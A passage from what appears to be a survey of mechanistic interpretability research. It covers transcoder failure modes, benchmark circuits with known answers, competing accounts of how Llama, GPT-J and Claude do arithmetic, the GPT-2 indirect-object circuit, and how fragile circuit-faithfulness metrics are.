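output = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b),

where p is the repeated list and p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has a value of 1 on the repeated list and outputs all three 1s at once. One active feature does the work of three, so the pressure to keep few features active rewards it. The individual features for those three places shifted so that they no longer responded to the repeated list.

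The transcoder's output for that list is still correct, but its mechanism is different. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.5, the original layer lowers only the first output. The new feature, taken by itself, falls from 1 to 0.5 and lowers all three outputs. Someone who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorized the list, when it treats that list like any other. Such features became stronger with more repetition and more pressure towards sparsity.

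Olah's remedy is to compare the Jacobians as well as the outputs. A Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated list, each output of the original layer responds only to its own input, while the memorizing feature makes each output depend on all three inputs. Penalizing the difference between the Jacobians during training removed this feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match for real models, because overlapping features probably blur their Jacobians. He asks readers to treat all his results with low confidence.

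The example shows that this error can occur, but not how common it is in transcoders for language models. Real models memorize some of their training data, so a transcoder for such a model ought to have features like this one. Olah could tell that the feature was false only because he had written the original layer.

### Whether the scores carry over

The main objection to building a known algorithm into a network, part of a wider dispute about toy tasks, is that researchers can't be sure the network resembles the ones they care about. Training a network naturally is more realistic, but then they can't be sure which algorithm it learned. *MIB* (2025), which presents a benchmark for larger language models, also calls InterpBench's tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

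Gupta and colleagues accept that results may differ in larger models, but argue that a method which can't recover the circuit here won't give faithful results there either. This seems too strong. Lindner and colleagues mention that some methods may depend on properties that only real models have, and the small gradients in InterpBench may be an example. A low score is a good reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't show whether the method or the artificial network is at fault.

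The case for known answers is stronger when researchers use them to calibrate their methods. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without known answers to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. On an unknown network, a researcher can't tell whether a surprising result is a discovery or an error. Researchers noticed the failed faithfulness test on frac_prevs and the false memory in the transcoder because they already knew the algorithm. Neither result depends on the ranking of methods carrying over to language models.

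Each artificial network in InterpBench currently does a single task and has too few features for much superposition, so the benchmark can't properly test methods designed to separate overlapping features. Gupta and colleagues suggest making the networks harder by training many circuits into each one.

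## Arithmetic in large language models

"What month is six months after August?" is a problem in modular addition. August is month 8, 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 12, so the answer is February. A small transformer trained only on modular addition can solve such problems by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. A large language model learns to answer the same question from ordinary text. Since both map the same inputs to the same outputs, researchers can ask fairly directly whether they use the same algorithm.

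Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They had good reason to expect rotation, because Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, and the weekdays as points on another. On a circle of twelve months, half a turn from August leads to February. The rival algorithm doesn't need the circle:

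1. Convert the month to a number (August becomes 8).
2. Add the offset as in ordinary addition (8 + 6 = 14).
3. Convert the sum back to a month (14 becomes February).

Both algorithms give the same answer to every question, but they differ in their intermediate results. If the model rotates, "six months after August" and "one month after January" should produce the same intermediate result, since both answers are February. If the model adds, the intermediate results should be 14 and 2.

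### Fourteen or February

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to twice the length of the cycle. They also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. Llama answered 65% of the month questions correctly, 71% of the weekday and hour questions, and 97% of the sums. It got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those that ran past December. This is evidence against rotation, because moving past December on a circle is no different from moving past any other month.

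To find where the model combines the month with the offset, the researchers used distributed alignment search on the activations at the last token. They trained it separately for each task on 3,584 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly and tested it on 512 other pairs. In layer 18 of 32, just before the feed-forward part, they found eight-dimensional subspaces for the starting month and the offset, with interchange intervention accuracies of 93% and 98%. Just after the feed-forward part, the accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and a subspace for the resulting month reached 85%. Weekdays and hours gave the same pattern, with scores between 94% and 99%. For ordinary sums, the researchers could isolate the result (97%) but not the two numbers being added (62% and 64%).

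These scores show where the calculation happens, but they don't distinguish between the algorithms. Under both, the model should answer "February" when a swap inserts the result of "six months after August". The researchers therefore swapped activations between tasks, copying the result subspace from "six months after August" into a run on an ordinary sum, where the model has to answer with a number. If the model adds, it should output 14.

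The model output 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases. Questions with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers, and the swap never made the model more likely to answer with a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some answers were too high by 100 because the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in month questions, where it never needs it. In the opposite direction, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce "February". Swaps of this kind gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they did so about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without intervention.

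The swaps also explain some of Llama's mistakes. It usually gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. But when the researchers copied the result from month questions it had answered wrongly into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Weekdays fit less well. The researchers assumed that Monday was 1, but the swaps from weekday questions into sums gave results that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, so they adopted that numbering for the swaps. In a later experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering in these experiments after seeing the results, the weekday scores are weaker evidence than the scores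 for months and hours.

### Circles for a decimal system

Llama does use circles to add, but not circles of 7, 12 or 24 positions. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to predict the sine and cosine of

2π(a + b) / T

for every period T up to 150. The period is the number of steps in a full turn, so a circle with T = 10 records the last digit and a circle with T = 2 records whether the sum is odd or even. They could recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 reliably. All of these divide 100, which suits a decimal system. The same probes found the same circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The circle of months was present where the model reads "August", but at the last token a circle for the answer only became reliably detectable in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

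A circle with 100 positions could represent any sum up to 99 by itself, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas the circle with two positions puts them on opposite sides. The small network that adds modulo 113 also combines several frequencies to make neighbouring numbers easier to distinguish.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers changed the positions on them. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". On average this worked in all the tasks, but only after the researchers had made the circles ten times as large as the model's own. It worked much better for some questions than for others, and largely failed for "three months after January". The circles in layer 18 therefore influence the answer but do not fully control it.

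Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in layer 18, they measured the share of its output vector's length that lay in the result subspace for ordinary addition. They chose a cutoff of 40% by eye, which gave them 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. All but one of the neurons they found for the other tasks were among these 28. The table shows the effect of removing the 28 neurons, and of instead removing all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward part. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers only offsets within one cycle.

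| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

So 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to all four tasks. They don't perform the whole calculation, because the other 31 layers stayed in place throughout and the model still performed well above chance without these neurons.

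The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. In the cyclic tasks, many of the 28 take one reading from the starting point and the other from the offset. In the hours task, for example, one reading of neuron 8887 is high when the time is a multiple of five, and the other is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron then pushes the activations in a fixed direction on a circle with five positions. The pushes from all the neurons in a group add up to an arrow that points roughly at the answer's remainder after division by the period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the arrow on the five-position circle points roughly at 2. When the researchers removed only the two parity neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

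This is an unusually detailed account of a calculation in a language model, and it rules out rotation on the circle of months as the main method. It covers only one model and only forward offsets, not questions such as "four months before July". Nobody has yet explained how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where most mistakes seem to occur.

### Numbers on a helix

A year earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models use the Clock algorithm for ordinary addition. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama-3.1-8B, which got 98% right, and in two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which got 81% and 77% right.

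According to their account, a model represents a number a by its position on a line and on four circles at once:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The list in brackets has nine entries, and C is a matrix fitted to the data that maps them to activations. The representation is called a helix because that is the shape traced by a point that moves along a line while going around a circle.

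To test the formula, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations for that number with helix(a) for the right one, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. At its best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations for the right number. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result isn't simply due to the formula's flexibility. The original helix did worse than the nine directions on three other tasks, including division and multiplication, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

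In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build helix(a + b) there, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

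The evidence is better for the helix than for the Clock. The Clock combines two numbers by multiplying their sines and cosines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in the model. They say they don't know exactly how the model gets from two helices to one. The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with the angle of their sum, so finding circles at both ends doesn't show which method the model uses. Helix(a + b) also explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and the researchers suspected that Llama uses additional methods.

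The account makes sense of GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. The final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. A person whose answer is 10 too low has usually forgotten to carry, but GPT-J was not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than 10.

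### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They found no single algorithm and argue that the models instead combine many narrow rules, each of which makes some answers a little more likely.

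One example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in the smaller Llama is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in the inputs, such as an even first number. Suppose one of them raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Together, these two rules would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules would have to separate them. No rule is reliable alone, but more rules support the correct answer than any other.

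The researchers first looked for the circuit. They replaced the components outside it with their average activations and measured the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. By this measure, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 96% across the four operations, and about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer were enough to keep it high. These figures show that few components are important, but they would be the same whether those components ran the Clock algorithm or a collection of rules.

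To identify the rules, Nikankin and colleagues compared the inputs that activate each neuron with the inputs that match a rule, and assigned the neuron to the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched a rule by this test. They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on problems that matched the rule, and by less on other problems. Removing the neurons for all the rules that apply to a problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

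This is good evidence that the neurons are specialised, but weaker evidence for this particular set of rules, because the researchers came up with the categories after looking at the neurons, a limitation they mention. The account also explains little about when the model fails. The researchers expected fewer rules to apply to the problems the model gets wrong, but slightly more did. The neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less on those problems.

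### Tracing a sum without a hypothesis

In all three studies, the researchers had at least a rough idea of the kind of structure they were testing for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead began without a proposed algorithm for addition. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its feed-forward layers with a transcoder with 30 million features, then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on a single prompt. They labelled the features by looking at the inputs that activate them.

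For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but exactly, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the model answers 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but nothing in the graph corresponds to that method.

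The feature for "6 + 9" was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and its last digit comes from adding 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. A dataset built to test a hypothesis about addition would probably not have included journal citations, so this example shows an advantage of starting without a hypothesis.

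The researchers give no figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain. They report that, overall, their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs describe the substitute, and a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different route from the original model, as in Olah's example with absolute values. The swap in the citation is more convincing because it changed the original model's answer. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire concluded that such transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance, but may break a mechanism into different pieces than other methods do.

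### Four accounts of one skill

| Account | Models | What the account explains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition shared between tasks (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | With only 28 neurons kept in one layer's feed-forward part, 86% of sums are right instead of 95% | How the sum becomes a month |
| Helix and Clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Formulas for 1% of GPT-J's neurons keep about 75% of the performance with their real inputs | How two helices become one |
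| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | Rules match 91% of the important neurons, in a circuit that is 96% faithful | Why some problems fail |
| Parallel paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No overall figure | How much the graph leaves out |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which account is best. The accounts also overlap. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic because it follows a narrow rule. It is also part of a circle with period 10 because its activity repeats every ten numbers. In Claude, it would belong to the path for the last digit. The approximate path may correspond to the line in the helix or to its largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

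The accounts conflict over whether the parts form a single procedure. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because both the helix and the heuristics studies include GPT-J and Pythia. The swaps between tasks in Llama seem to me the best evidence on this question so far.

The model computes 14 on the way to answering a month question with "February", even though the answer to such a question is never a number, and the same 14 works as the result of an ordinary sum. Rules that only made certain answers more likely would not need to produce it. The model may still compute the 14 with a collection of narrow rules, since each of the 28 neurons contributes only a small amount. But these contributions add up to a value that later layers use, so a description of the algorithm can include that value as an intermediate variable.

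It is harder to tell how the model combines two last digits, because a table with an entry for every pair of digits and a rotation on a circle with ten positions give the same result for all 100 pairs. A transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, so it might turn a smooth rotation into separate features such as "6 + 9". The multiplying neurons in Llama look more like the Clock, whose formulas need products, but for ordinary sums Feucht and colleagues found no multiplying neurons that took one reading from each number.

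### The dispute over toy tasks

Researchers disagree about whether tasks like addition modulo 113 are worth studying. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network trained on that task, argues that toy tasks have known answers, so researchers can use them to practise and to check their methods, but he ranks them below other work. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objects that the field studies easy, hand-picked cases. ARC replies that researchers have to understand small models first.

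The arithmetic studies partly support Nanda. His small network was a good source of hypotheses about language models, but those hypotheses still had to be tested on the language models themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from his network, and without it they would have had less reason to fit sines and cosines to a language model. The general idea of numbers on circles carried over to Llama, but the details did not, because the small network treats its 113 numbers as unrelated symbols and settles on frequencies such as 14 and 35, while Llama uses periods that suit decimal notation. Anyone using the small network to predict how Llama handles months would have expected a circle with twelve positions in the wrong place.

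The case for using networks with known algorithms to check methods is stronger. Nobody knows the true algorithm in GPT-J, so researchers can't score the helix and the heuristics against it, as they can with a compiled network. But they could build one network that adds by rotation and another that adds by narrow rules, and see whether each method of analysis tells them apart. If the method for classifying heuristics also found rules in the rotating network, its 91% figure would be much weaker evidence for heuristics. None of the four studies includes such a comparison. Nanda's low ranking also has some support, since researchers used attribution graphs to find two paths for addition, and the use of those paths in citations, without a toy network to suggest them.

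Casper's objection fits much of this evidence too. The three studies of open models use numbers that fit in a single token, and their main interventions use problems that the model already gets right. Some language models split numbers into digits, so they must need further steps to combine them. Lindsey and colleagues openly present their examples as successes. The wording of the question also matters. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama's accuracy for offsets within a year was 19%, compared with 81% for the plain question. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 19% to 13%, so they still played some part, but understanding the addition step well does little to explain why the model did so badly before the removal.

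Although arithmetic is an easy task, it is still a fair test because it can expose weak methods. Addition has an exact rule, and researchers have studied it in the same few models with several methods, yet they still disagree about whether those models run an algorithm. If researchers can't settle this for addition with these methods, there is little reason to trust the methods on tasks where nobody can write down the rule. However, success on arithmetic would not show that a method works on harder tasks.

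Whether ARC's position holds depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers learned where Llama adds and what it stores without first finishing the analysis of small networks, so a partial explanation of a large model doesn't have to wait for that analysis. But none of the four accounts meets ARC's standard for an explanation yet, because nobody can deduce from the weights that Llama will answer 65% of the month questions correctly or that GPT-J will get 81% of its sums right. ARC has not managed such an estimate even for its 432-parameter network. Anyone who wants to predict a model's error rate from its mechanism, and not just describe how it gets most answers right, therefore has good reason to start with small networks.

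## Finding the indirect object in an English sentence

Addition has an exact rule for the correct answer, but most English sentences can continue in many ways. In place of a rule, researchers can use a template, a sentence pattern with gaps, to narrow the choice until one next word stands out. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the expected word is "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. A program can fill the gaps with other names, places and objects to produce thousands of sentences whose answers the researcher knows in advance.

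Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used 15 such templates to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They filled the templates from a list of 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all single tokens, and used each template with the two names in either order. They measured the logit difference, which is the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". It averaged 3.56, and "Mary" scored higher than "John" in 99.3% of sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calculates that a difference of this size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

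However, the probability of "Mary" was only 49%, which probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" but give another word, such as "the", a higher probability than either.

### Three steps and 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues proposed this algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
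2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used a method they call path patching. The researcher runs the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave an apple to". The researcher then reruns the original sentence, replacing one head's activations with those from the copy, but only along the direct path to a chosen destination. All the other heads keep their activations from the original sentence. If the logit difference falls, the head was sending useful information to that destination.

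They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Signal the same thing, by way of the word after the first "John" |
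| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The first four classes carry out step 2, and the name movers carry out step 3. No class is dedicated to finding the names, so step 1 has no separate location. The evidence for the name movers is particularly good. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". When Wang and colleagues fed a name through one of these heads by itself, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

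Step 2 is less accurate as a description. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid a particular name, or to avoid a particular place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The results came close to

logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

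Position is 1 if the signal points to where the first "John" stands and −1 if it points to where "Mary" stands. Name is 1 for "John", −1 for "Mary" and 0 for an unrelated name. When both are −1, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". Position has more than twice the weight of name, so GPT-2 small mostly avoids whichever name is at a particular place in the sentence, while the written algorithm removes a particular name. Both give the same answers on the templates.

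### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads. They replaced each head's activations with their average at the same token over sentences that followed the same template but had three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name belongs in that place, but not the information about which name occurred twice. They also ablated each of the 26 heads at the tokens where it has no role in the circuit, which left only 1.1% of all head-token pairs intact.

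Wang and colleagues' first criterion was faithfulness. The logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This figure somewhat overstates what the attention heads do alone, because the feed-forward layers were left intact. Ablating all of those layers except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and they left the study of the layers' role for later work.

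A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a part that the model uses. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with either copy alone would pass a test of faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. The researchers suspect that the model developed these backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

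For completeness, they therefore required the circuit and the full model to react in the same way to any further loss. Write F(C without K) for the circuit's logit difference after removing a set of heads K, and F(M without K) for the model's after the same removal. The gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K inside the circuit. It was small when they removed random sets or whole classes. A search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers could not say what it had in common. The model evidently has other ways of finding "Mary" that the circuit does not include.

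Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head important. They found such a set for every head, although removing the least important heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit of about half the size, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, was about as faithful as the full one, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. So the larger circuit is a better description of the model, though faithfulness alone would not have shown this. In the search for the worst sets, however, both circuits did about equally badly.

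### What the template leaves out

Every sentence from these templates names two people, one of them twice, and the answer is the other. A model could therefore get every sentence right by following either a grammatical rule (choose the person who isn't the subject of the last clause) or a rule that requires only counting (choose the name that occurs once).

To tell the two rules apart, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice. The grammatical rule still gives "Mary", but the proposed algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. With the added sentence, GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, so that his name occurred three times, this happened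 in 0.4% of cases. The researchers had predicted this weakness from the circuit, though they acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit.

The model was still right about three-quarters of the time on sentences where the algorithm gives no answer, so it must be using something else there. Wang and colleagues don't know what, but they noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which could not happen in the original templates.

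Ordinary English has many more possibilities. John might give the apple to his sister, to "her", or to someone called Mary Ann, whose name takes more than one token. An earlier sentence might mention that Mary is allergic to apples. The logit difference compares only two names, so it ignores most of what a model does with such sentences. A circuit that raised the scores of "Mary" and "banana" equally would do as well by this measure as one that raised only the score of "Mary" by the same amount.

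### How the score depends on the test

The figure of 87% also depends on choices that have little to do with English. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the 26-head circuit with small changes to the procedure:

| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
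|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit at every token, and leave the circuit's own heads alone at every token | Lower |
| Use only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Average over more sentences with unrelated names | Higher |
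| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The last row concerns only how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so the most suitable test is to ablate all the other connections at those tokens. In this test, the median faithfulness score was well over 100%, which is no better than a low score because it means the circuit separates the two names more sharply than the model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one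 of its circuits, so the score can't be the share of a behaviour that a circuit explains.

Averages also hide large differences between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that even with a fixed procedure, the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by scoring too high on some sentences and too low on others.

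Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with frac_prevs, the compiled network that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x". One connection carries only token positions to the network's working attention head, and these are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input of the same length therefore changes nothing, so the connection doesn't belong to the circuit. Setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, so under that test the connection does belong. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic methods against the list of connections that matter under zeroing, although the methods relied on swaps, and all three appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when they were adjusted to work on connections and graded against the list for swaps.

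Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the sentence about Mary and John, zeroing activations would make the task include whatever leads the model to predict a name. Replacing them with averages over sentences with other names preserves that mechanism and tests only the choice between the names. Either method is valid, but a researcher who reports 87% has to say which of these tasks the circuit performs.

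The choice of examples can also matter. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent repeated another agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. The circuit scored 0.66 in the original study and 0.72 in the repeat, because one of the evaluations had used only some of the examples.

### One dataset, one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object to a more basic assumption, that a model treats all the examples in a dataset in the same way. Researchers who use automatic methods to find circuits usually define a task only through a dataset. The method estimates how much each connection in the model affects the answer to each example, averages these estimates over the dataset, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. This always produces a single circuit, and no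 step tests the assumption.

To show what can go wrong, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a model has to remember what belongs where. If a text has put a key in box D and a rose in box C, for example, the model should continue "Box D contains the" with "key". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of connections each time. Their faithfulness score is

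(circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where each term is an average logit difference and the baseline is the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a negative score is worse than the baseline.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

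The circuit for each task is nearly useless on the other task's examples, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. It is largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores might well look for a single algorithm behind it.

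The result held for all ten pairs of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested with their main method, and for seven of the nine they tested with a cruder way of estimating the effects. One of the two exceptions was this pair, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Mixing can therefore go unnoticed, but doesn't always.

### Variants of the same task

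A single task might involve several unnoticed mechanisms, which matters more than mixing addition with boxes, since nobody is likely to do that by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 examples for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. For the indirect-object task, they changed the order of the names, added a third person, inserted an extra sentence, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

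They then compared variants that differed in one respect, in up to three models. A circuit found on one variant transfers to a second if it scores about as well on the second as the circuit found on the second. They judged "about as well" by resampling the test examples many times and measuring how much the score varied by chance. The fourth task in the table, sequence completion, is to continue a list that appeared earlier.

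| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Results were worse on the indirect-object task, where only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

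Transfer in only one direction can mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Llama, the circuit found on sentences with three people scored 0.98 on ordinary sentences with two, higher than the 0.90 scored by the two-person circuit. On sentences with three people, the two-person circuit scored only 0.57, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98. Handling a third person seems to require connections that the simpler sentences don't need.

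In the passive sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", the answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver, not the indirect object. In Llama, the circuit found on ordinary sentences scored 0.90 on passive ones, compared with 0.88 for the circuit found on passive sentences. The results were similarly close in the other two models. So the circuit apparently finds the other person, whatever her role in the sentence. This fits the algorithm Wang and colleagues wrote down better than it fits the name of the task.

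Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs test transfer from names to letters, which failed in every model. The letter sentences end in "Person", a word that has already occurred several times, so the model may be able to find the answer another way.

But a failed transfer can also have less interesting causes. The search doesn't always find the best circuit for a variant. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.89 on sentences with an extra clause about Mary, while the circuit found on those sentences themselves scored 0.56. When tested on letters instead of names, the circuit from sentences with both orders of names scored 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, but the circuit from subject-first sentences scored 0.77. Most of the gap therefore depended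 on the choice of sentences with names. For one of the seven pairs, which involved entity binding, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 points, only slightly more than the 5.3 that chance alone could produce.

Other work makes the general conclusion more plausible. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence and examines the signals that pass between its heads. The circuits for the indirect object fell into distinct clusters, and the heads in different clusters received different signals for identifying the name. This is more direct evidence of several mechanisms than a low transfer score, because it concerns the signals passed between heads.

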